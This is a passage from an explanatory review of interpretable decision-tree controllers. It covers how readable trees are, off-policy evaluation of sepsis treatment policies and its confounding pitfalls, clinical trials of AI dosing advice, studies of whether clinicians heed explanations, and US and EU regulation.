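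Kinská and colleagues call a tree explainable if it has at most 15 nodes, which means at most seven tests and eight leaves. Of their 38 test problems, 15 had such a tree when no loss was allowed (ε = 0), 28 when ε was 0.000001, and 30 when it was 0.01. For numerical reasons, the tool could not handle some problems with ε at zero, which may explain part of the jump from 15 to 28. The counts use the smallest tree from 12 configurations of the tool.

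A very small tree may leave many decisions unspecified. If it recommends an action that isn't available, the controller picks an available one at random. That is harmless when all the choices are equally good, but an operator may not want a plant to behave that way. The limit also applies to expected performance from the starting state, so the tree can still make bad choices in rare situations. The five-node robot policy, for instance, risks sliding into an obstacle more often than the best policy does. A controller meant to prevent blackouts may be needed only for such rare situations.

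None of the controllers in these two studies came from a neural network. The guarantee would be hard to transfer to most distilled trees because nobody has a complete model of the internet or of a patient with sepsis. With a good simulator, engineers could still set a maximum loss and estimate whether a smaller tree stays within it.

### Following one decision and understanding the policy

Smaller trees are not necessarily easier to understand. In *Comprehensibility of Classification Trees* (2014), Piltaver, Luštrek and colleagues warn that measures such as the number of leaves don't closely match how well people understand a tree. In *What makes classification trees comprehensible?* (2016), the same group examined the number of leaves, the number of branches at each node, the tree's depth and layout, and how far down the tree a person has to go to answer a particular question (question depth).

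A tree's depth, the number of tests on its longest path, matters because doubling the number of leaves in a balanced tree adds only one test to each path. *Improving the Validity of Decision Trees as Explanations* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that people can understand explanations with up to five to nine conditions. By that standard, a person could follow a single decision in a balanced tree with 200 leaves, which takes about eight tests, but could not take in the whole tree. Real trees are often unbalanced. The power-grid tree that Dmitruka and Freivalds distilled has only 100 leaves, but its longest paths have 18 tests.

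Experiments suggest that trees help people follow individual decisions. In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), participants answered sets of five prompts using a tree, a list of rules or a small neural network. They were faster with the tree and the list than with the network, and rated both as easier to use and interpret. The reported statistics imply only about 15 participants, and a neural network is easy to beat on readability.

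*Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) reports a stronger test, in which 231 people recruited online predicted what a learned policy would do. On average, those given a tree answered over one more question correctly than those given either of two written descriptions. Yet participants rated one of the descriptions as more useful than the tree. Researchers therefore can't judge how well people understand a tree just by asking whether they like it.

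People also seem to care most about their own case. Participants in *EUCA* (2021) saw several kinds of explanation, and one of them called the tree "the most logical one". Others wanted it to highlight the branch that applied to them, and some found even a two-layer tree unnecessary on the first screen.

A highlighted path is enough for an operator who wants to know why a video player has just dropped to a low bitrate, but not for an engineer who wants to change a threshold, because the change could affect many other states. A program can check some properties of the whole policy without anyone reading every leaf, as An and colleagues' program did for heating setpoints. But such a program will only report violations of rules that someone has thought to specify.

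### Testing both on the same trees

Researchers could settle the dispute for a particular controller by fitting trees with 5, 10, 20, 50, 100, 200 and 500 leaves and publishing each tree's return and its agreement with the network. They could then give tasks using the same trees to the people who would work with them. Some tasks should require reading only one path, such as naming the action for a given state. Others should require understanding the whole policy, such as listing every situation in which the controller picks the lowest bitrate, finding a fault the researchers planted, or predicting the effect of changing a threshold.

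A single tree can both control the system and be read by engineers if return levels off at 20 leaves and engineers can still find the planted fault in a tree with 50. If return keeps rising up to 500 leaves but engineers start missing the fault at 30, the operator will need a large tree to control the system and something else for engineers to read.

No published study seems to have combined the two tests. The closest work is in medicine, though its trees classify patients instead of controlling a system. In *Optimizing Decision Trees for Enhanced Human Comprehension*, researchers trained people to use trees to decide who needed further tests for suspected cancer, and found that understanding varied with the tree's characteristics. They then built a model to predict which trees people would understand best. When they used it to choose trees for a second task using Crohn's disease data, people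 understood the trees better and classified more accurately.

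## Whether past patient records can show that a treatment tree is better

Engineers can run a video or scheduling tree in a simulator to measure how much performance it loses, but researchers have to judge a treatment tree from the records of patients whose clinicians chose treatments without it. *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) uses sepsis records to examine how far estimates from such data can be trusted.

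### Reweighting the patients who match

Importance sampling, the basic method of off-policy evaluation, relies on patients whom clinicians happened to treat as the tree would have. Each patient gets a weight:

w = product over all decisions of (tree's probability of the recorded action ÷ clinicians' probability of the recorded action).

The estimate is then

return of the tree = sum of (w × recorded return) ÷ number of patients.

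A tree always chooses the same action in the same state, so it gives each action a probability of either 1 or 0. Suppose it would start a vasopressor at the first decision, as 40% of clinicians do for such patients, and give no fluids at the second, as 80% do. A patient who received this treatment has a weight of 1/0.4 × 1/0.8, or about 3.1, and so also represents about two similar patients whose treatment differed. A patient whose doctor chose differently from the tree even once has a weight of zero.

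With enough patients, and if the records include everything that influenced both treatment and outcome, the estimate is correct on average. Gottesman and colleagues found that this basic version, applied to real sepsis records, gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. Researchers therefore usually divide by the sum of the weights instead of the number of patients, which keeps the estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes but introduces some bias.

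### How quickly the matches run out

A sepsis record can contain 18 treatment decisions, one every four hours. If clinicians choose the tree's action half the time, the chance that they choose it all 18 times is 0.5¹⁸, or 1 in 262,144. The table shows how many of 20,000 patients' records should match the tree at every decision.

| Agreement at each decision | Share of patients who match throughout | Expected matches among 20,000 |
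|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0004% | 0.08 |
| 70% | 0.16% | 33 |
| 80% | 1.8% | 360 |
| 90% | 15% | 3,002 |
| 95% | 40% | 7,944 |

At 50% agreement there would probably be no match at all. If there were one, that patient's outcome would determine the whole estimate.

The calculation assumes that decisions are independent and that every patient stays for all 18. But the treatment of a stable patient who needs no drugs may match the tree at every decision, and the doctor has fewer chances to depart from the tree when a patient leaves early. Real records can therefore contain more matches than the table suggests, but these patients are unlikely to be typical.

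Gottesman and colleagues found that, of 3,855 test patients in MIMIC-III, an average of only 25 received treatment that matched their learned policy throughout. Those patients stayed for an average of 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always takes the clinicians' most common action, the closest a fixed policy can get to current practice, matched the treatment of only 167 patients. In one of their comparisons, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors appeared best, because the only patients whose treatment matched it had needed neither.

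Matches can also have very unequal weights. The effective sample size measures this:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ sum of the squared weights.

Four patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If one has a weight of 97 and the others have 1 each, the effective sample size is 10,000 ÷ 9,412, or about 1.06.

### Cautious trees and bold ones

Matsson and colleagues fitted behaviour-cloning trees to clinicians' treatment choices. Allowing the two most common sepsis treatments, instead of only the most common one, raised the effective sample from 64 patients to 278 and left estimated survival almost unchanged, at 87.3%.

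Bolder policies had higher survival estimates, but these were based on much less evidence. Choosing whichever of the two most common treatments had the better average outcome gave an estimated survival of 90.4%, based on an effective sample of 16 patients. Two reinforcement learning methods designed to stay close to clinicians' choices also had small effective samples, of 19 and 7. For the second method, the middle half of the estimates ran from 67% to 93% survival, so the policy could be much worse or much better than current practice.

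These figures come from an easier problem than the one in the table above, because Matsson and colleagues followed sepsis patients for only 24 hours, or about six decisions. Over three days, the tree that always gives the most common treatment would probably have matched almost no patients. For arthritis, where most patients stay on the same drug, a tree of the same kind had an effective sample of 406 patients, compared with 3 to 7 for policies learned by reinforcement learning.

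Researchers can also avoid zero weights by evaluating a slightly different policy. In *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Sun and Tang (2025) evaluate a policy that takes 90% of its choices from the learned policy and the rest from the clinicians' usual behaviour. A clinician's disagreement with the learned policy then multiplies the patient's weight by 0.1 instead of setting it to zero, but the estimate no longer describes the learned policy alone.

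Another method trains a model on the records and uses it to predict what would happen under the new policy. It doesn't need patients whose treatment matched the policy throughout, but it may have to extrapolate for treatments that clinicians rarely gave. One such model in Gottesman and colleagues' study gave their policy a score of about 70. Survival was worth 100 points, but later rewards were discounted, so a policy under which every patient survived a stay of average length would score only about 50. The model was in effect predicting that nobody would die and that patients would leave intensive care in about half the usual time.

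### Sicker patients receive more treatment

More records would reduce the uncertainty, but they wouldn't correct bias in how clinicians chose treatments. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), in *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, trained a policy on 21,189 intensive-care stays and found that such policies are biased against aggressive treatment. Sicker patients receive more drugs and are also more likely to die. If the policy groups them with healthier patients, the drugs appear to do harm.

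Suppose a leaf contains 100 mild and 100 severe cases, with these invented results:

| Patients | Number | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Mild, no vasopressor | 80 | 76 (95%) |
| Mild, vasopressor | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Severe, no vasopressor | 20 | 8 (40%) |
| Severe, vasopressor | 80 | 48 (60%) |
| All without a vasopressor | 100 | 84 (84%) |
| All with a vasopressor | 100 | 67 (67%) |

The drug makes no difference to mild cases and raises survival in severe ones by 20 percentage points. Yet across the whole leaf, survival is 17 points lower among patients who received it. Importance sampling is wrong in the same way if it uses the same leaf. Half the patients received the drug, so every match has a weight of 2, and the estimates are 84% survival for never giving it and 67% for always giving it. The true figures are 67.5% and 77.5%. Adding a million patients in the same proportions would leave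 the estimates unchanged but make them look more certain.

Liu and colleagues reduced the bias by giving more weight, when grouping patients, to the measurements most closely related to treatment, shock and death. Patients in the same group had then received more similar doses, but some of the mixing remained. Even with the new groups, their model gave a policy of almost no treatment about the same value as the clinicians' own, which is hard to believe. The model also rejected 69.9% of the clinicians' decisions with 99% confidence. That confidence came from refitting the model to resampled records, which measures the effect of chance but can't detect a bias present in every sample.

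A readable tree can help expose this problem. If a leaf recommends no vasopressor both for patients with a lactate level of 2 and for patients with a level of 8, a clinician could object that it combines very different cases. If lactate is in the records, the researchers can split the leaf by lactate level. But if the doctor chose the dose after seeing mottled skin or hearing a worrying history, and nobody recorded it, no test in the tree can separate those patients. Matsson and colleagues warn that hidden differences like this could inflate the estimates for trees that choose treatments by their average outcome.

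Confounding can also arise at the end of life. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that doctors often stop vasopressors because they have moved a dying patient to comfort care, not because the patient has recovered. The data don't label which reason applied, so a tree fitted to clinicians' choices might learn to withdraw the drug from very ill patients whom doctors could still save.

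### Removing the patient's prognosis from the score

*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) tests how much of an apparent improvement can come from patients' initial condition. The study used data on 44,894 stroke patients from a Korean registry to evaluate policies that chose among six drug strategies, first in the acute phase and then at discharge. Although each patient had only two decisions, the effective sample size for importance sampling was about 94, so Rhee relied mainly on fitted Q-evaluation, which learns to predict the future reward under the new policy.

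The reward depended mainly on the patient's disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead). When it also included a penalty for early deterioration, the learned policy appeared to beat the doctors by 0.0101 points (p = 0.0002). Rhee then predicted each patient's outcome from information recorded before treatment and scored only the difference between the actual and predicted outcomes. A patient with a predicted disability of 4 who ended at 3 counted as a success, while one with a predicted disability of 1 who ended at 2 counted as a failure. After Rhee corrected the deterioration penalty in a similar way, the gain fell to 0.0025, which could easily be due to chance.

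The correction can also remove part of a real treatment effect, but Rhee estimates that it removes no more than about 27%, and the gain fell by 75%. A common check for unmeasured confounding had given the original result a very strong score. The check didn't detect this problem because it tests for outside factors that affect both treatment and outcome, not for a reward that already reflects how ill the patient was.

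The study is a preprint by a single author at a medical AI company. It concerns stroke, so it doesn't show how much of any sepsis result is spurious, but sepsis researchers could apply the same correction to their own rewards before claiming that a tree saves lives.

### One-hour and four-hour decisions

Sun and Tang list 13 earlier studies of reinforcement learning for sepsis, 11 of which used four-hour steps. Steps this long can hide the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure falls at one o'clock, a doctor starts a vasopressor at two and the pressure recovers by three, the record for noon to four may show a nearly normal average pressure alongside a vasopressor dose.

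They trained policies with time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on the same 18,377 stays from MIMIC-III. The table shows the results for their more stable method when they trained and evaluated each policy with the same time step. Patient survival under the clinicians' treatment was 94.1%.

| Step | Most decisions per patient | Estimated survival | 95% interval | Effective number of patients |
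|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80 | 95.8% | 93.5–97.9% | 48 |
| 2 hours | 40 | 95.2% | 92.6–97.1% | 81 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 94.9% | 92.5–96.7% | 162 |
| 8 hours | 10 | 94.1% | 92.0–95.7% | 306 |

Shorter steps had higher estimates but smaller effective samples, because each extra decision is another chance to differ from what the clinicians did. All four intervals include the clinicians' 94.1%, so none of these policies is clearly better than current practice.

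Sun and Tang also evaluated policies on records divided into steps of other lengths. On one-hour records, the policy trained with eight-hour steps reached 93.3%, below the clinicians, while the one trained with two-hour steps reached 96.3%. The order changed when they used a neural network to estimate the clinicians' choices during training. On eight-hour records, the four-hour policy moved from last to first, at 97.1%.

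Sun and Tang favour time steps of one or two hours, which performed best overall with their more stable method. But the differences are small compared with the uncertainty, and the learned policies still chose very different doses from the clinicians. A researcher who tries several step lengths and reports only the best score could easily mistake a lucky choice of length for a better treatment.

### Criticism and testing of the AI Clinician

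The AI Clinician, a sepsis policy published in 2018, learned from 17,083 patients and sorted their states into 750 groups, according to *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care* treats the policy as a major success. Part of the evidence for it is that fewer patients died when their doctors' doses matched its suggestions.

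Gottesman and colleagues had criticised this kind of evidence earlier the same year. They plotted mortality against the difference between the recommended dose and the actual one, and deaths were lowest where the two matched. The curve was much the same for a policy that chose doses at random and for one that never treated anyone, because the patients whose doses were furthest from the recommendation were mostly very sick patients on very high doses. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote both this critique and the AI Clinician paper.

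Grouping patients' states can also make a policy unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues repeated a simpler grouping with different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. In 2019, Jeter and colleagues questioned whether the AI Clinician had learned optimal treatment. Sun and Tang cite Jeter and colleagues' concern that four-hour steps miss rapid changes. Rhee says the 2018 AI Clinician paper doesn't report a fitted Q-evaluation to confirm its main estimate.

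Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), several of whom had helped design the AI Clinician, tested it for four kinds of hazardous decision in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*. On MIMIC-III records, the AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than clinicians did in three of the four scenarios. This is useful evidence that the policy avoids some obvious dangers, but it is not evidence that patients would live longer.

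The next step was a trial in shadow mode, in which the software runs on current patients without affecting their care. The Health Research Authority's *AI Clinician XP1* describes a plan to do this in two British hospital trusts while hiding the recommendations from the doctors on duty. A shadow trial can reveal faulty data connections or strange doses, but not whether the recommended doses save lives, because patients still receive the treatment their doctors choose.

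A second study, XP2, was meant to show the recommendations at the bedside in four intensive-care units. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *AI Clinician XP2* lists a target of 64 participants, including the doctors, and describes the study as preparation for a large randomised trial. MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2 Pilot Study* lists planned measures that include whether doctors agreed with the doses, but not whether patients survived. The study was due to finish in June 2023, but AI Analytics' *AI Clinician XP2* gives its status as unknown, with no update since February 2023. Neither its results nor the randomised trial seems to have been published.

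### A vasopressin rule tested in other hospitals

Kalimouttou and colleagues' OVISS study (2025) tested a learned treatment policy on records from hospitals that had not supplied its training data. The policy covers when to add vasopressin, a second drug for raising blood pressure, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. ESICM's *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (2025) reports that the model was trained on records from 3,608 patients at five Californian hospitals. The researchers then tested it on 628 more patients from the same hospitals and 10,217 from data covering 277 American hospitals.

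The odds of death were 19% lower when doctors' decisions resembled the model's. If 40% of the other patients died, for example, that would mean about 35% of these patients did. The result was consistent across the external data, so it wasn't peculiar to the Californian hospitals. But if doctors everywhere tend to give vasopressin to certain kinds of patients for reasons missing from the records, the external data will have the same bias.

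The model also departed far from practice, recommending vasopressin for 87% of patients when only 31% received it. Lesnick notes this gap in a summary for physicians and calls the study interesting but not practice-changing. The Bottom Line's *OVISS* points out that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials don't rule out a benefit from better timing, but they are a good reason to test the model's advice before following it.

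### What a decisive trial would compare

A trial of almost the right form already exists for vasopressin. The *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic (VASSPR) Cluster-Crossover Randomized Trial* describes a trial that randomly assigns hospitals to one of two strategies and switches them between the two over time. Doctors add vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute under one strategy and 0.4 under the other. The main outcome is death within 28 days. Each strategy amounts to a tree with a single test, although neither is the OVISS model.

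A trial of a distilled sepsis tree could use the same design to compare the tree's advice with usual care. Doctors could override the tree, and the researchers would count every patient in the group they were assigned to, whether or not the doctor followed the advice. A third group, treated with advice from the original neural network, would show whether distillation had raised or lowered the number of deaths. The trial could also deal with the comfort-care problem by enrolling only patients due to receive full treatment, as XP2 planned to do.

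Treatment trees should be judged by patient survival. Clinical Trials Arena describes a randomised trial of an AI tool that gave doctors feedback on following a sepsis protocol. Compliance rose from 70.1% to 82.9%, but deaths within 30 days didn't change significantly. With only 301 patients, the trial could have missed a modest effect on deaths.

Detecting a modest effect takes many patients. Matsson and colleagues estimated that always giving the most common sepsis treatment would raise survival from 85.8% to 87.1%. A trial with two groups would need more than 20,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference that small at the usual 5% significance level, and more if it randomised whole hospitals.

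Researchers could use a readable tree to make the trial smaller. The tree's advice can't change the outcome where it matches what doctors would do anyway, so they could enrol only patients who reach leaves where the advice differs from usual practice. If those leaves cover a fifth of patients and account for the whole benefit, the difference in survival is five times as large among those patients as among all patients, and the trial needs roughly a twenty-fifth as many people.

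## Whether readable trees change what operators and clinicians do

Designers of tree controllers often argue that operators and doctors will trust a controller they can read. "Trust" can mean at least four things, and each needs separate evidence.

| What "trust" may mean | Evidence it would take |
|---|---|
| Willingness to deploy | Operators choose the tree for a real system after turning down a network that performs as well or better |
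| Ability to predict the controller | People who have the tree forecast its actions in new states better than people who don't |
| Ability to catch its errors | People who have the tree stop more bad decisions without also stopping more good ones |
| Permission from a regulator | An authority accepts the tree where it would refuse or restrict the network |

A doctor might correctly predict that a tree will withhold a vasopressor and still not notice that the patient needs one. A hospital might also deploy a controller whose decisions nobody on its staff can predict.

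### What operators want

In *Demystifying Deep Learning in Networking* (2018), Zheng, Liu and colleagues warned that opaque neural networks would be hard to debug, defend against manipulation and trust in new conditions. Their example was DeepRM, a neural network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. When they made one job slightly shorter, DeepRM started it first, although it would block the other job, and average slowdown rose from 4.3 to 4.95. An administrator could hardly have foreseen this from the network's weights.

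Zheng and colleagues write that developers and administrators often favour models they can inspect over opaque ones "when they have similar performance". This is weaker than the claim that engineers would accept a worse rule because they understand it. The stated preference supports replacing Pensieve with a tree that loses less than 1% of its score, but not replacing a wind-farm network with a tree that costs millions of euros more. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier work for this preference and did not survey administrators themselves.

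The wind-farm study comes closer to supporting the stronger claim. Bruninx and colleagues say that most companies keep a weaker price rule instead of switching to a neural network because they need to justify their decisions. But this is the researchers' account of the industry, and companies may have other reasons to keep the rule, such as the cost of changing it.

Debugging would be better evidence, especially if done by someone with no stake in the method. In the network and building studies described earlier, the people who found faults by reading trees had helped develop the methods. Metis's designers found and repaired Pensieve's missing bitrates, and Ruddick and colleagues found the tree that charged a battery at the wrong time of day. Trustee's developers also used their own tool, but they examined models other people had built, which is a harder test. None of this shows whether a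 network engineer or building technician would have found the same faults.

Zhongshan Hospital has used a neural network without a decision tree to recommend insulin doses since December 2022, according to *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*. The system shows an explanation beside each dose. A readable tree therefore isn't always required for deployment, though the explanations may have helped.

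Clinicians interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw more need for explanations when a decision was complex, and some thought junior staff needed them most. Several preferred explanations that matched how they already thought about a patient, which could be a problem because a bad recommendation may come with a familiar explanation.

### Doctors who saw a dose and a reason

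Nagendran and four colleagues at Imperial College London tested whether explanations affect prescriptions in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*. They recruited 86 intensive-care doctors in 2023 or earlier and showed them sepsis cases on a computer. For each case, the doctor chose a fluid dose and a vasopressor dose for the next hour. After four practice cases, each doctor saw 12 more, divided among four conditions:

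- the patient's data alone;
- the data and a chart of what other doctors had given similar patients;
- the data and the doses recommended by the AI Clinician;
- the data, the recommended doses and an explanation.

Different doctors saw the same patient under different conditions, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information moved the dose.

| Information added | Average shift in fluid (ml per hour) | Average shift in vasopressor (micrograms per kg per minute) |
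|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 | 0.04 |
| AI recommendation | 90 | 0.05 |
| AI recommendation and explanation | 85 | 0.05 |

The AI recommendation changed prescriptions significantly, but the explanation had no measurable additional effect. Seeing other doctors' doses did not shift prescriptions by a statistically significant amount. The reported shifts include changes in either direction, so chance differences between doctors probably account for part of them.

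Doctors also rated the usefulness of the explanations at only about 2 out of 5 on average. Those who gave higher ratings did not follow the explained advice more closely, so asking doctors whether an explanation helped is a poor way to find out whether it affected their decisions.

The explanation was a list, not a tree. It contained the five measurements on which the patient was closest to the average of the group the AI Clinician had chosen. This explained why the patient was placed in that group, but not why the group was given that dose. Some doctors said the measurements made little physiological sense. A tree's path would at least have shown which thresholds led to the dose, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from trees.

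The experiment also can't show whether following the advice was wise, because nobody knows the correct dose for these patients. A larger shift could therefore mean better treatment or misplaced confidence.

### Catching unsafe advice

To study errors, the same group ran a more realistic test that included deliberately bad advice (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025, *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*). Thirty-eight intensive-care doctors each treated six patients in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a working monitor, paper charts and a researcher playing the nurse. They chose doses before and after seeing on-screen advice written by the researchers. The advice was safe for four patients and contained an extreme overdose or underdose for the other two.

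The doctors said they would stop a machine from carrying out 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. The study's headline figure of 92% also counts cases where the doctor asked for a senior opinion. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about 13 would have gone ahead without the senior opinions and about six even with them. The nurse then argued for the unsafe advice in one case per doctor and persuaded two of the 38 doctors, both juniors, to let it through.

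Doctors may do worse when an error is less obvious. The 2023 paper cites a study in which only 10% of 50 general practitioners rejected wrong AI advice about a skin problem.

The ward screen always showed four explanations alongside the dose:

- how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives, based on Q values;
- the predicted change in the patient's short-term risk of death;
- the five most important measurements;
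- the three most influential training examples.

The doctors always saw the advice with explanations, so the 83% can't show whether the explanations helped. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) provides a clue from eye-tracking glasses, with usable recordings for 19 doctors. They looked at the screen more when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the gaze rests on one place) compared with 704 for safe advice. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommended dose. Each explanation drew about 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference too small to detect reliably with 19 people.

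So the doctors seem to have recognised a dangerous dose mainly from their own knowledge. Festor and colleagues also found that the doctors did not look back at the chart or monitor more often after unsafe advice. A tree might help more with a moderate error, where the dose looks reasonable but the path uses a faulty reading or omits an important symptom. To test that, researchers would have to plant such errors and randomly assign doctors to see the dose alone or the dose with its path.

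### Turning a tree's path into sentences

A language model can rewrite a path for people who find threshold tests hard to follow. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, tried this in a simulated search-and-rescue mission, where an engineer clears rubble and a medic treats victims. Their method has three steps:

1. Distill the controller into a decision tree with the DAgger loop.
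2. Take the path that the current state follows through the tree.
3. Give the path to a language model, along with a description of the mission and some examples, and have it explain the action.

If the engineer walks past visible rubble and the decision path tests only whether rooms remain unexplored, the language model can infer that the engineer is exploring first and will clear the rubble later.

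For each row of the next table, the researchers manually checked 20 explanations written by GPT-4. They used handwritten controllers, so they knew the true goal behind every action.

| Controller and situation | Strategy correct | Exact goal correct |
|---|---|---|
| Clears rubble first, goal several steps away | 70% | 75% |
| Clears rubble first, goal one step away | 100% | 100% |
| Clears rubble first, action fits both strategies | 90% | 85% |
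| Explores first, goal several steps away | 90% | 25% |
| Explores first, goal one step away | 100% | 70% |
| Explores first, action fits both strategies | 90% | 35% |

Across these 120 explanations, the text gave the wrong strategy 10% of the time and the wrong goal 35% of the time. Without the path, the language model usually assumed that the engineer would clear rubble first. When the engineer was exploring and the action fitted both strategies, the model never named the right strategy.

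Zhang and colleagues then asked 29 university students to predict the controller's next move before and after reading an explanation. The odds of a correct prediction were about four times as high with the language model's text as with no explanation. If half the predictions had been right without an explanation, 80% would have been right with the text. The students did about as well with the model's text as with explanations written by a human expert.

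The odds of a correct prediction were 18 times as high with the language model's text as with the path written out as a list of tests. The text was only a fourfold improvement over no explanation, which implies that the bare path made predictions worse. However, comparing the path with no explanation wasn't one of the study's hypotheses, and the estimates are imprecise, with a standard error that puts the 18 anywhere from about 5 to 61. Engineers who know their system might also do much better with a bare path than students facing an unfamiliar game. Still, a printed path clearly isn't useful to everyone.

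The participants couldn't reliably identify false statements in the explanations. They predicted the next move much better with text based on the tree's path than with text based on recorded states and actions, but liked both about equally. In interviews, some said that an explanation that didn't fit this controller could still be valid for a different one. A fluent paragraph can therefore hide an error that an expert might have spotted in the tree's original tests. Showing the exact path beside the text could reduce this risk.

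### Independent review under US rules

In the United States, software that recommends treatments to clinicians can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four legal criteria. The Food and Drug Administration explains them in guidance reissued on 29 January 2026, FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). In short, the software must:

1. not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements from monitoring equipment;
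2. work from medical information such as symptoms, individual test results and treatment guidelines;
3. support a clinician's decision with recommendations, without directing it;
4. let the clinician independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

A tree helps most with the fourth criterion. FDA (2026) describes software that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram but fails this criterion, partly because clinicians can't see which variables influenced its suggestions. A tree's path would show those variables. But the software also fails because its makers don't adequately describe the patient data behind it, and a tree doesn't supply that description. The guidance recommends plain-language information on how the developers built and validated the software, and a warning when a patient's data are missing. It also advises against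 overloading clinicians, so a highlighted path would follow that advice better than a printout of 200 leaves.

A sepsis tree that recommends one pair of doses every four hours would probably remain a medical device however readable it was. The FDA does not consider the fourth criterion met when a decision is urgent, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasoning. In a briefing for industry, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA officials explained that urgency now counts only under this criterion and no longer under the third. They also said the agency doesn't intend to enforce device rules on software that gives a single recommendation if only one is clinically appropriate and the other criteria are met, but sepsis dosing rarely has only one appropriate answer. If the tree uses frequent readings from a bedside monitor, it would probably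 fail the first two criteria as well.

Matsson and colleagues' arthritis tree has a better chance of falling outside device regulation. Its decisions are months apart, which gives clinicians time to review the path through the tree, and it can offer several treatments instead of one. The FDA's examples of software that can fall outside regulation include software that prioritises treatment options for a patient's type of arthritis. The developers would still have to explain their data and validation.

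Software that fails a criterion stays under the FDA's oversight as a device rather than being banned. Its makers may have to show that it is safe and effective, and a readable path can't replace that evidence.

### High-risk systems in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including safety components in electricity supply and road traffic, and medical software that an outside body must assess before sale. A tree that disconnects customers to protect the grid could therefore be covered, while one that picks video bitrates almost certainly isn't.

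The EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. Providers must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, guard against relying on it too much, and override or stop it. The Act doesn't require a tree or any other type of model. It also sets duties on risk management, data quality, record-keeping, accuracy and robustness, and a tree's readability doesn't by itself satisfy any of these.

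The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act itself lists, such as critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

Under both sets of rules, a deployed tree has an advantage over a surrogate tree, whose path may not show why the network made its decision. The provider of a surrogate would have to show how often it disagrees with the network, particularly in states where a wrong action would do the most harm.
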